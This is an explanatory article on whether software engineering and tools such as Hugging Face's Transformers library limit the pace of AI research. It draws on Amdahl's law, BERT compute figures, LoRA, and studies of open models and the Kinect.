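# Whether software engineering and tooling limit the pace of AI research

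## What does it mean for software to limit AI research?

Most artificial intelligence research today is on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer sets the weights by working through examples, a process called training. Researchers test an idea by writing software and running it on specialised chips, so the pace of the field may depend on how hard that software is to write, to reuse and to run on many chips at once. Some researchers have argued that this kind of engineering is the main limit on the field's pace. Others think the main limit is computing power, data, or people's judgement about which ideas to test. AI systems that write code now offer a way to check, because if engineering was the main limit, research should speed up considerably as engineering takes less work.

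### One experiment, from idea to result

Suppose a researcher thinks that a change to attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word of a text to the others, would let a model read long documents at lower cost. She first writes the model in a framework, a general programming library for defining and training neural networks. The main ones are PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. She specifies how the model turns its input into a prediction, and the framework calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, which is required for training. This calculation is long to do by hand and much the same for every model. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, who interviewed 23 machine-learning practitioners for a study at MIT, say this is why developers standardised it early. All 23 used one of the three frameworks.

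She can sometimes start from a pretrained model instead of random weights. Somebody has already trained such a model on a large general dataset, and others can use it as it is or adapt it. The usual way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. For example, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot came from fine-tuning OpenAI's language model GPT-3. But existing weights may not fit a new kind of attention, so she probably trains a small model from scratch.

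Next she prepares the data, writing scripts to clean the text and cut it into the pieces the model reads. She gets less help here because datasets differ so much. Then she debugs. A mistake in an ordinary program tends to make it crash, but a neural network with a mistake may still train and perform slightly worse, as Denny Britz points out in *Replication Issues in AI research*.

The program now needs chips, and on a shared cluster a scheduler such as Slurm holds the job until enough graphics processors are free. The job uses experimental compute, which is computing power for trying out ideas, as distinct from the compute for the final training run of a model that a company releases. Once the job starts, a compiler and a set of kernels turn the framework's instructions into work for the chip. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation, such as attention, on a graphics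 processor or other accelerator. Because this researcher has changed attention, there may be no fast kernel for her version, in which case she must write one or accept a slow run.

Training can take hours, days or weeks. Afterwards she scores the model with an evaluation script on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and compares it with an existing method. She may have to repeat the whole run with different random starting values, because luck alone can change the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists real-world bottlenecks that tests of AI research skill do not capture, including the long wait to learn whether an algorithmic improvement worked. A small, quick trial does not always shorten the wait. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which reports interviews with AI researchers, includes the caution that some algorithms fail at small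 scale but work at large scale.

Last, she decides what to try next, and no framework helps her much with that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering from research at about this point. It describes engineering as writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, and research as choosing experiments, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to pursue.

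### Three meanings of "software progress", and two kinds of result

People use the phrase "software progress" for at least three things. The first is better tools, such as a library, compiler or kernel that lets the same researcher get the same model running with less effort or in less time. The second is better algorithms, usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. A method that reaches the old score with half the compute is an algorithmic gain even if its code took a year to write. The third is cheaper programming labour. The price of an hour's coding can fall sharply while the tools and algorithms stay the same, and AI coding agents have had roughly this effect. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), some research staff at leading AI companies now delegate all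 of their coding.

In practice the three are hard to separate. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. Because the contest measures time, both better learning methods and faster kernels count, so the factor of 33 doesn't measure algorithmic efficiency alone. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also estimated the labour behind the improvements. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked an AI model. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each one-percent speed-up, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour, though METR stresses how uncertain this is. According to the interviews, most of the hours went into ideas that failed. Cheaper labour would lower the cost of those failures, but a contributor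 would still have to think of the ideas and run them.

It is unclear how far cheap labour leads to better algorithms. A METR research note (2026) on economic models of AI that speeds up AI research identifies the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship of all.

A second distinction is between frontier research, which produces methods or capabilities that no one had before, and diffusion, which spreads existing capabilities to more users and uses. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, writing in about 2022, recall that handling a network with a million weights was a substantial engineering feat a decade earlier, while by the time they wrote, anyone with an internet connection and the right hardware could download one with over 170 billion. Such a download greatly expands what that person can do, but it adds nothing to what the best laboratories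 can do unless she uses it to discover something.

AI use can spread without any progress in frontier research. Anthropic describes a scenario it considers unlikely, in which model capabilities stay at today's level and their use still spreads through the economy for years. Software could therefore severely limit diffusion while only mildly limiting frontier research, or the reverse, and we could not distinguish these cases by counting downloads or users.

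### How much could faster engineering help?

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage holds back output even when the other inputs grow. A formula from computer design gives a rough estimate of how much a bottleneck limits output. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl asked how much faster a whole program could get if only one part of it could run faster. The same reasoning applies to a research project.

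Let p be the share of a project's calendar time that goes on engineering, and let s be how many times faster the engineering becomes. If the project used to take one unit of time, the engineering now takes p/s and everything else still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a ten-week project includes four weeks of engineering (p = 0.4), making the engineering four times faster cuts those four weeks to one. The other six weeks don't change, so the project takes seven weeks, a speed-up of 1.43. Even if the engineering took no time, six weeks would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 10/6, or 1.67. If engineering took seven of the ten weeks instead (p = 0.7), the same fourfold gain would make the whole project 2.1 times faster, and the limit would rise to 3.33.

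| Share of time on engineering (p) | Engineering 4× faster | Engineering 10× faster | Engineering takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 2.11 | 2.70 | 3.33 |

The gains also shrink quickly. In the first example, engineering takes up only one of the seven weeks that remain after the fourfold improvement, so a second fourfold improvement would speed the project up by a further factor of just 1.12.

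So a lot depends on p, which is easy to overestimate. It should include only the time during which everything else waits for the code. Because training is slow, researchers commonly run several experiments at once and program one while another trains. If a researcher spends 70% of her working hours on code, coding may hold up her project for much less than 70% of its duration. Similarly, a company in which most employees work four times faster need not move four times faster overall, because its pace is limited by whichever step is now slowest.

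*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to work with AI agents, which take the place of extra processors. Agents can speed up the routine subtasks, but a person still has to think through the new part of the problem. Adding agents therefore brings a project closer to its maximum speedup without raising that maximum. The paper acknowledges that its simulations cannot confirm this, because they start from the same assumptions.

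The main weakness of Amdahl's law as a guide to research is that it assumes the project stays the same. When experiments get easier to run, people run more of them, and different ones. The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar objection in 1988, that users who get a faster machine tend to give it bigger problems. Suppose the team in the first example still spends four weeks in ten on engineering, but does it four times as fast. In ten weeks it completes what would have been 16 weeks of engineering at the old speed, plus six weeks of other work. That total of 22 weeks' work is a speedup of 2.2, compared with 1.43 under Amdahl's law. The higher figure is generous because it treats all the additional code as worth having, when most of it would need chips to run on and someone to interpret the results. *The Novelty Bottleneck* accepts the objection only for routine problems, where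 agents let people tackle more in the same time.

Some of the extra work would not otherwise have been done. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 its model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes didn't save Anthropic four years, because no one was going to do that work, but they were still a real benefit. A formula for how long an existing project takes doesn't count that benefit.

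"Everything else" also changes when the engineering improves. The possible gains from AI assistance mentioned in Forethought's interviews include removing subtle bugs and designing better experiments. Catching a bug before training saves a wasted run, and a faster kernel shortens the run. One participant in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online debate about AI forecasts, accepts that excellent choices of experiment could partly make up for slow coding and slow runs, but maintains that the slowest step can still hold back the whole process. But if every researcher has four times as many experiments ready to run, the queue for chips gets longer, unless more thought can substitute for more compute.

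In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones models research using three quantities: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The first two closely resemble p and s in Amdahl's law. The law has no parameter for the third because it assumes that no amount of one kind of work can replace another. Amdahl's law is best read as a cautious estimate for a fixed project.

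### An early statement of the claim

In January 2017 Denny Britz, then at Google, published a short essay titled *Engineering is the bottleneck in (Deep Learning) Research*, which he called a rant. Clark (2017) quoted it that month in *Issue 26* of his newsletter Import AI, alongside news of PyTorch's release.

Britz, who had spent most of his time in graduate school implementing research ideas, estimated that more than 90% of most papers he came across was existing work, such as datasets, preprocessing, evaluation metrics, and standard models for comparison. Ideally, researchers would reuse this work and do only the new part. In practice, they spent weeks reprocessing data and rebuilding other people's models, and sometimes had to track down the authors to learn which unpublished tricks made a method work. Each rebuilt version also introduced small differences that no paper mentioned. Britz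 guessed that there were hundreds or thousands of these, and asked how anyone could then credit a 0.5% improvement to the new idea. Amdahl's law doesn't cover this second problem because it deals with how long work takes, not whether the results are true.

He blamed all this on a lack of tools. He wanted standard frameworks, data repositories, well-documented code and automatic evaluation, which he thought would be simple to build. But a good part of the essay is about academic incentives. Advisers dismissed problems as "just an engineering problem", which he came to understand to mean that a paper about them would not pass peer review. Authors left out the fine print because it made their results look less impressive. Researchers whose experimental setup nobody else could use had less competition, and those who published readable code risked someone finding a bug and forcing a retraction.

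The essay is weak evidence because it is one engineer's recollection, mostly of academic work, and contains no measurements. The 90% describes what goes into a paper, so it is not a value for p. "Most of my time" would put p above one half and the ceiling on speedup above a factor of two if those hours delayed all the other work.

Britz later put more weight on incentives. In *Replication Issues in AI research*, which includes a post of his from May 2020, he writes that a common codebase with standard data loading and hidden test data looks easy to build, and that nobody builds one mainly because academic culture does not reward it. In 2017 he had credited frameworks with removing hidden differences between experiments, but he now described high-level frameworks such as Keras, which make many choices for the user, as the most common source of confusion he had seen. He also cited a study that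 rebuilt published methods for metric learning, a technique for teaching networks which items are similar. The methods from 2006 and 2019 performed about equally well when compared under the same conditions.

He expected researchers to ignore most technical fixes as long as incentives stayed the same. But he thought a product that saved individuals time could spread among them until institutions had to accept it. GitHub, the code-sharing site, spread this way as employees began using it without waiting for permission.

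## How do model libraries make a pretrained model cheap to use?

Britz complained that researchers spent weeks rebuilding models that others had already built. A model library removes much of that work. It packages model architectures behind one interface and loads their trained weights, so a user can run a published model without rewriting its code. The main example is Transformers, named after the transformer, the attention-based design behind most current language models. The company Hugging Face maintains the library and a model hub, a website where anyone can download trained weights and datasets.

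### From a copy of BERT to version 5

The Transformers library began as a copy of a single model. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented a language model trained at Google to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. After brief fine-tuning, the model set new records on eleven language tasks. Google released the weights, but its code ran in TensorFlow. Weights are only arrays of numbers, so a researcher who worked in PyTorch could download them but had no program that could use them.

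Hugging Face wrote a PyTorch version of Google's BERT within weeks. Files in *PyTorch implementation of Google AI's BERT model* (2018) date from 3 November of that year. PyPI's *PyTorch Pretrained Bert*, a later description of the package, shows what the work involved. The engineers rewrote the model operation by operation, in six variants for different tasks. They also rewrote the code that prepares the text and added a script to convert Google's weight files. They needed their own version of Adam, the standard rule for updating weights during training, because Google's differed from PyTorch's in two details. Then they ran the old and new programs on the same text and compared the models' internal values. The typical difference was less than a millionth.

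Hugging Face announced version 5 of its Transformers library on 1 December 2025. According to the announcement, *Transformers v5* (2025), the library had grown from 40 architectures to more than 400 in the five years since version 4, and from 20,000 installations a day to over 3 million. Installations are a poor count of users, because automated test systems often reinstall a package each time they run.

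The most drastic change in version 5 is that the library now works only with PyTorch. It drops TensorFlow, the framework it first translated code from, and Flax, which builds on JAX. *Write Once, Run Everywhere with PyTorch Transformers* (Cuenca, 2026) puts the code removed at 231,000 lines. The release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, also describe a new way of loading weights and a move from minor releases every five weeks to weekly ones. The library had reached version 5.22.2 by 6 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026).

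### What happens when a user loads a model

Suppose a researcher wants BERT-large, the bigger of Google's two models, to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. She writes two lines:

```
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("bert-large-uncased")
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained("bert-large-uncased")
```

The library first fetches a small configuration file from the hub. The file names the architecture and gives its dimensions, which for BERT-large are 24 layers, 1,024 numbers to represent each piece of text, and 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation). "Auto" in the commands means that the library uses this file to pick the matching program. The researcher doesn't have to find the settings in a paper, where some may be missing.

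Next the library runs the architecture code, which builds the network with no trained weights in it yet, so she doesn't have to reimplement the model. *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) divides every model in the library into a tokenizer, a transformer and a head. The head is a small last layer that turns the transformer's general representation of a text into an answer for one task. Here the head chooses between two labels, so it needs about 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 new weights, which start out random. The other 340 million or so weights come from Google.

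The library then downloads those weights, keeps a copy on her disk, and puts each array in its place in the network. Sometimes the file's layout differs from the program's. For example, a file may store three attention matrices separately while the program uses them joined into one. Version 5 handles this with a list of conversion rules for each architecture, and can reverse them when the user saves the model. In 2018 the package could download a few of Google's models in converted form, but for any other TensorFlow weights the user had to run a conversion script.

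The tokenizer splits text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 30,000 entries for BERT. For example, it splits "puppeteer" into "puppet" and "eer". BERT learned from this numbering, so a tokenizer that numbered the pieces differently would give it meaningless input. A researcher can load the tokenizer under the same name as the model, without reconstructing the original rules.

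Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a function called pipeline, which applies a model to a common task, and a class called Trainer, which fine-tunes one. Trainer feeds in examples, measures the error and updates the weights, and it can spread this work over several graphics processors. The researcher still has to choose the model, collect labelled examples and judge the results.

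### Weights save computing, software saves programming

Reusing the released weights accounts for most of the computing that a model library appears to save. The BERT paper gives enough figures to separate the library's contribution from that of the weights.

Google pretrained BERT-large for four days on 16 Cloud TPUs, its own AI accelerators with four chips per unit. That is 16 × 4 × 24 = 1,536 Cloud TPU-hours. The smaller BERT-base took four units for the same four days, or 384 Cloud TPU-hours. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) gives the same figures for BERT-base. It also cites Nvidia's report of a BERT training run that took 79.2 hours on 64 of its V100 graphics processors, or about 5,070 processor-hours.

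Devlin and colleagues report that anyone starting from the pretrained weights can replicate the BERT paper's results in at most one hour on a single Cloud TPU. Pretraining BERT-large took 1,536 TPU-hours, roughly 1,500 times as much TPU time. Users usually try several settings, which narrows the gap. The paper recommends trying two batch sizes, three learning rates and three training lengths. All 18 combinations would take at most 18 hours, about 1/85 of the pretraining time. But the 1,536 hours exclude the trials that led up to that pretraining run.

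All of this saving comes from Google's release of the weights, not from the Transformers library. A researcher willing to use Google's TensorFlow code had the saving as soon as Google released them. If Google had kept the weights private, she would still have had to pay for 1,536 hours of pretraining, however good the library was.

The library lets a user load a pretrained model in two lines of code instead of porting it to another framework. According to *Modular transformers*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation, a contribution that adds a new model to the library rarely takes fewer than 3,000 to 5,000 lines. About 1,000 of these are the model itself and 500 are the code that prepares its input, while much of the rest is tests, documentation and boilerplate. Somebody who ports a model only for her own use could skip some of that, but she would still have to check that its outputs match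 the original's. The port would probably take days or weeks for an engineer who knows both frameworks.

| What the researcher has | Computing for one BERT-large task | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The paper only | 1,536 Cloud TPU-hours, then up to 1 | Model, tokenizer, pretraining and fine-tuning code |
| A library but no weights | 1,536 Cloud TPU-hours, then up to 1 | Pretraining data and a training script |
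| Weights for another framework | Up to 1 Cloud TPU-hour | A port of over 1,000 lines, and checks |
| Weights and a library | Up to 1 Cloud TPU-hour | A few library calls |

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) argue that publishing a model's code makes it cheaper to reproduce and build on, and that releasing its weights lowers the cost far more. They don't measure this, but the BERT figures support it for a university group with few chips. They also note that even pretraining a BERT model can cost too much for academic projects. A company with plenty of chips and few engineers might benefit more from the code than from the weights.

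AI that writes code also affects the two savings differently. A coding agent can port a model, and checking the port is fairly mechanical because its outputs can be compared with the original program's. Hugging Face is already building a tool that finds the existing architecture closest to a new one and drafts the conversion. The programming that a library saves is therefore becoming less work anyway, but easier programming doesn't replace 1,536 hours of pretraining.

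### LoRA and a model of 2026

Fine-tuning now also requires a lot of memory, because models have grown. Mistral Medium 3.5, an open-weight model that Mistral AI released in 2026, has 128 billion weights, about 375 times as many as BERT-large. Training all of them requires storing each weight's value, the direction in which to change it, and two running averages that the Adam optimizer uses. In a common setup, this takes about 16 bytes per weight, or roughly 2,000 gigabytes for the whole model, far more than one graphics processor holds.

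Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2021, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone. Most of a transformer's weights sit in large matrices. Take one such matrix W with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning would change all d × k of its entries. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction to it, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices:

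new W = W + B × A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, called the rank, is a small number such as 16. The product BA has the same shape as W, but training changes only the r × (d + k) numbers in A and B. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it has about 67 million entries. With r = 16, A and B together have 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 entries, which is 256 times fewer. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from the original model.

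If the same ratio held for all of Mistral Medium 3.5, the user would train about 500 million numbers, which take 8 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The frozen weights need no running averages and take 128 gigabytes at one byte each, in the 8-bit format FP8. The total is about 136 gigabytes instead of 2,000, plus working memory for the text being processed. LoRA saves much less computing than memory, because every training example must still pass through the whole model. LoRA also depends on a low-rank correction being enough for the task. It often is when the user wants to change a model's style or teach it a narrow task, but less often when she wants to teach it a lot of new material.

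LoRA is an algorithmic advance, but using it depends on tools. A companion library called PEFT attaches the thin matrices to a loaded model in a few lines of code. Transformers did not support training on top of FP8 weights until version 5.22.0, released on 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The same version supports Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte before training starts, so most users will have the code to train that model but not the hardware.

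### Why the library repeats itself

The Transformers library deliberately repeats code that programmers would normally write once and reuse. Hugging Face's *Don't Repeat Yourself* says that the library contains more or less the same attention code over 50 times, in the files of different models. The maintainers' rule, set out in Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025), is one model, one file. A researcher should be able to read everything a model does from top to bottom and change it without hunting through layers of shared code. She can also alter one model's attention without breaking 400 others. Such a file is a good starting point for the researcher in the first section, who wanted to test a new kind of attention.

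This makes more work for the maintainers. By October 2025 the library had a million lines of Python, and one short function for encoding the positions of words appeared in more than 70 files, so fixing a mistake in it meant changing every copy. For years the maintainers marked copied passages with a comment, and an automatic check kept the copies identical, but the model files still grew by about 362 lines a day.

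The maintainers' remedy was to let contributors write only the code that differs from existing models. The file for a model called GLM, for instance, takes one component unchanged from Microsoft's Phi-3. It takes its attention from Meta's Llama and redefines a single layer. A program then expands this short file into the full one that users read and run. Growth in the code that people maintain by hand fell to about 25 lines a day, roughly one-fifteenth of the earlier rate. The maintainers point out that lines of code are only a rough guide to effort. The count also leaves out the expanded files, which somebody still has to read when something goes wrong with a model.

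*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examined the change histories of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers up to September 2022. In all three, the company that ran the project made about 80% of the changes and outside companies made about 20%. Each company therefore does most of the work on code that its rivals also use, and it can decide by itself what to drop.

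When Hugging Face announced version 5 of its library, one commenter objected that researchers would rather have each model's code in plain PyTorch, without the library.

### One definition for many programs

To serve thousands of users, people use an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which runs many requests together, manages memory closely and uses fast kernels. This is usually faster than running code written to be easy to read. Each engine once needed its own version of each model, so whenever a laboratory released a new architecture, several teams would rewrite it.

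Inference engines can now take a model's definition from the Transformers library. The library's model files calculate attention by calling a function named in the configuration, so an engine can substitute its own faster function and keep the rest of the model as written. Hugging Face claims that a model becomes available in these engines as soon as the library adds it, and quotes an SGLang developer who expects his team to spend less time reimplementing models and more on kernels. Training tools use the same definitions. Hugging Face's *Transformers* describes the library as a pivot between frameworks that lets a model defined once work with most of them. These claims come from the company and its partners, and nobody has published a count of the hours saved.

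Tools that share one definition also share its faults. In late October 2026, the maintainers had to issue a patch because a change to the library had stopped vLLM from loading models that come with their own code.

With a hosted interface, users don't have to install anything. The hub has long offered a box on some model pages where visitors can type a sentence and see the model's output. For heavier use, a company runs the model on its own machines, and the user's program sends it text over the internet. Many providers and engines accept requests in the format OpenAI uses for its own models. The example code in Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* uses OpenAI's client software to talk to a vLLM server, and version 5 of Transformers includes a server that accepts the same format. A program written for one model can therefore often switch to another by changing the server address and model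 name.

Someone using a hosted model doesn't need a graphics processor or knowledge of PyTorch, but usually can't look at the numbers inside the model, change its architecture or be sure that the provider won't replace it next month. These limits may not matter much to somebody building a product, but they can make a hosted model unsuitable for research on how models work.

### Where reuse breaks

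Loading a model may take two lines of code, but choosing one and deciding whether to trust it can take much longer. Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 practitioners about how they pick and adapt models from the hub, then checked measurements of the hub for the problems they described. The practitioners wanted to know where a model came from, whether they could reproduce its results and whether it would run in their own setting. They ran into missing information, performance below what the publisher had claimed, and risks in the models. Twelve interviews can establish that these obstacles exist, but not how much time they take.

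Some models lack documentation partly because publishing them has become so easy. An uploader can describe the training data and known biases on a model card, a page that accompanies the model, but the model will load without one. According to the version 5 announcement, more than 750,000 sets of weights work with Transformers. If a user finds one with no record of its training data, she can't tell whether that data included her test questions, which would make the model's score unreliable.

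Incompatibilities between library versions also make models harder to use. LMMs Engine's *Transformers 5.0 Migration Guide*, written for users of a tool that trains models on text and images, says that Qwen3.5 needs version 5.3.0 or later, while LLaVA-OneVision1.5 needs a version before 5.0.0. A researcher who wants to compare them has to keep two installations. Version 5 also removed an option that researchers have used to switch off individual attention heads and find out what each one does. The maintainers advise anyone who needs this option to stay on version 4, which will not get the newest models.

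Even when the same two lines still work, they may behave slightly differently. Version 4 loaded weights as 32-bit numbers by default, while version 5 keeps the file's precision. This often halves the memory a model needs, but it can also change the results a little, and a researcher rerunning an old experiment may not realise why.

Silent errors are worse because the program keeps running. According to the notes on the new tokenizers in NewReleases, the setting that tells the library which tokenizer a model needs was wrong in most cases. The problem surfaced when version 5 began to enforce the setting. The October 2026 release notes reproduced by Releasebot include several more examples. Transparent parts of an image could reach a vision model as black pixels. A chart with black lettering on a transparent background might therefore have become a black rectangle, and the model would still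 have answered. Another bug could match images to the wrong requests when the HunYuan-VL model processed several requests at once.

Such mistakes also spread to modified copies. In May 2026 the Hugging Face page for Mistral Medium 3.5 carried a notice of a correction to the model's configuration, with a warning for people who had already compressed, converted or fine-tuned it. Before model libraries, each group that rebuilt a model added its own small errors, as Britz complained. Now that groups share a library, most of them have the same errors, so their results are easier to compare, but agreement between those results is weaker evidence that the code is right. The surest way to catch such an error is still to run the original program and the copy side by side on the same text, as Hugging Face's engineers did in 2018, but this is possible only if the original developers have released their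 program.

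## Do open libraries and models lead to more research?

Open libraries and released model weights save researchers a lot of work. Whether the field learns more as a result depends partly on how researchers use the saved time. They could run experiments nobody had tried, or produce small variations of each other's papers.

Open libraries and models may lead to more research by letting more people take part. Besiroglu and colleagues count 23 models with more than a billion weights released in 2022, of which industrial laboratories alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. A university group that can't train such a model can still study one whose weights are public. Open libraries can shorten each experiment, so a researcher can run more of them. Sharing code also lets groups compare results without first working out how their programs differ. When Google made TensorFlow public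 in 2015, it hoped that people would exchange ideas "much more quickly, through working code rather than just research papers", according to Wired Campus' *What Google’s New Open-Source Software Means for Artificial-Intelligence Research*.

### What practitioners report

*How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) draws on the 23 interviews mentioned in the first section. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell summarise the three effects identified from the interviews as standardisation, faster experiments and new kinds of experiment, and communities.

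Standardisation means that most people settle on the same tools. In 2016, at least five frameworks were popular. By June 2022, 62% of the publicly available code for papers used PyTorch, so a student who knew PyTorch could read most of it.

The evidence on experiments is more mixed. PyTorch Lightning, an add-on to PyTorch, prints a summary of a model's weight matrices, which can save hours of debugging. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also claim that some tools let researchers think of models they could not have imagined before. Their example is the Tree-LSTM, a network whose structure follows the grammatical tree of each sentence. TensorFlow originally required a programmer to lay out the whole calculation before running any of it, while Torch, PyTorch's predecessor, ran one instruction at a time, so a network could change shape with every input. But the claim is too strong, because Richard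 Socher and colleagues had published networks shaped by such trees in 2011, before TensorFlow or PyTorch existed. Running one instruction at a time probably made these networks much easier to write.

Communities form around open tools because users report faults, write tutorials and sometimes become contributors. The interviewers heard of several major contributors who began as users and later got jobs at the organisation behind the project, but they did not measure how common this is.

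Every interviewee called open-source tools a crucial part of their work, but none could know what they would have discovered without the tools. The interviewers thought that describing a model in a framework was no longer a bottleneck by 2022. If they were right, even much better frameworks would have added little after that. The interviewers also argued that the tools favour deep learning over other kinds of AI, which would affect the direction of research even if its volume stayed the same.

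### Counting papers and code

Another approach is to count what people produce after a release. Besiroglu and colleagues searched every paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference between 2018 and 2022 for mentions of BERT and two close relatives, then checked which papers used or studied at least one of them. The number of such papers more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

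Part of that growth came from the conference accepting more papers, roughly 1,430 in 2019 and 2,330 in 2021. BERT's count tripled from at most 21 papers to 65, which raised its share from no more than 1.5% to 2.8%. The share therefore nearly doubled or grew somewhat more, which is a smaller increase than in the raw count but still substantial for one family of models.

The larger problem is that nobody could write a paper about BERT before BERT existed, so the count had to rise from zero. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) sets out two difficulties with before-and-after counts. We can't observe what researchers would have done without the release, and other things change over the same years. Without BERT, researchers might have written 65 other papers, perhaps about an older language model, or they might have done less because they couldn't afford to train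 anything comparable, and the count doesn't show which.

Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026), a more recent tally, searched the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI preprints for Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, two families of open-weight models. The share mentioning Llama peaked at 2.66% in late 2024 and had fallen to 1.92% by the summer of 2026, while Qwen's share grew from almost nothing to 1.30%. Some of Qwen's growth probably came from people who would otherwise have used Llama, so counting only Qwen papers would probably overstate how much research it added. The tally counts mentions, which are a loose guide to use.

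*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) measures language-model researchers' activity on GitHub, rather than which model they named. Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and the weights leaked to the public about a week later. Habibi used an event study, which follows an outcome before and after a dated event.

Even if activity rose after LLaMA's release, the timing makes it hard to tell whether the release caused the increase. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT less than three months earlier, and it released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA. Both gave people who worked on language models a reason to write more code in early 2023, whether or not they had Meta's weights. Comparing them with researchers in other areas wouldn't solve this problem, because ChatGPT mattered most to the people who wanted LLaMA. GitHub activity also measures effort rather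 than new research, since a new attention method and another chat program built on the same weights can both generate a lot of it.

### A natural experiment from motion sensing

A better test would use a tool that arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to research. The Kinect comes close. Microsoft began selling it in November 2010 as a $150 accessory for the Xbox games console, so that people could control games by moving their bodies. An electronics kit company offered a prize to the first person to get it working with other machines, and a Spanish student won within a week.

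Before the Kinect, researchers who wanted to record movement in three dimensions could infer depth from ordinary cameras, which took complex and error-prone software, or buy a specialised camera for $10,000 to $20,000 and still write a good deal of code to clean up its images. With the Kinect, a novice could get usable data without writing that code. The Kinect is therefore a reasonable analogue of a model library, which also packages specialists' work for people who could not easily do it themselves.

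Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used publications in computer science and electrical engineering from the four years before the Kinect's launch and the four years after. They looked separately at specialists, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and newcomers, who did so only afterwards. They matched both groups with other researchers who had similar earlier output, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics, then compared how much each group changed. Newcomers went from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, for instance, while their matches went from 1.09 to 1.02, a relative gain for newcomers of about 0.7 papers a year. The published estimates also adjust for career length and for trends that affect all researchers.

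To distinguish doing more research from doing different research, Furman and Teodoridis measured output (the number of papers), breadth (how many topics a researcher covers in one year) and trajectory (how far this year's topics lie from last year's). Breadth and trajectory can change independently. For example, someone who works only on labour economics and materials science covers few topics, but they are far apart, while someone who works on five neighbouring problems covers more topics that are close together. A program grouped the abstracts into about 50 topics by which words tend to appear together, so the results did not depend on the keywords that authors chose.

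| Change relative to matched researchers | Specialists | Newcomers | Newcomers, leaving out their motion-sensing papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics covered in a year | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| New topics, weighted by distance from last year's | +7% | +66% | +22% |
| New co-authors | +5% | +59% | +30% |

The results held when Furman and Teodoridis weighted papers by citations, which they take as a sign that quality did not fall. This is weak evidence, because a growing field has more researchers to cite its papers.

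The figures for newcomers are probably too high. Furman and Teodoridis identified newcomers by whether they published on motion sensing after the launch, and people who publish a lot are more likely to do that. If every paper had a 5% chance of involving motion sensing, a researcher with ten papers after 2010 would have a 40% chance of counting as a newcomer, and one with two papers about a 10% chance. Newcomers would then look unusually productive even if the Kinect had no effect. Matching on earlier output only partly corrects this, because it can't account for who was about to win a grant or hire students. The same bias affects the 36% rise in newcomers' papers on other subjects.

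The estimate for specialists is more trustworthy because Furman and Teodoridis could identify them from papers that already existed. It is also much smaller, at about one extra paper for every ten and a third of a topic in added breadth. On one measure, which uses a fixed list of research categories, the specialists' breadth declined, but by less than their matches' did. So a large fall in the cost of a tool produced a modest gain among specialists, who already knew how to work without it. Established AI laboratories may be in a similar position with open libraries.

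The effect on who took part seems larger. Among authors appearing in the database for the first time, the share with a motion-sensing paper in their first year rose from 1% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014. Established researchers also took the technology into subjects that were new to them. One who had worked on sound waves developed methods of detecting seizures in infants from audio and video together. Another researcher told Furman and Teodoridis that the field had been moving from capturing shape and motion to using them. Such work is research, but it may not have advanced the frontier of motion sensing.

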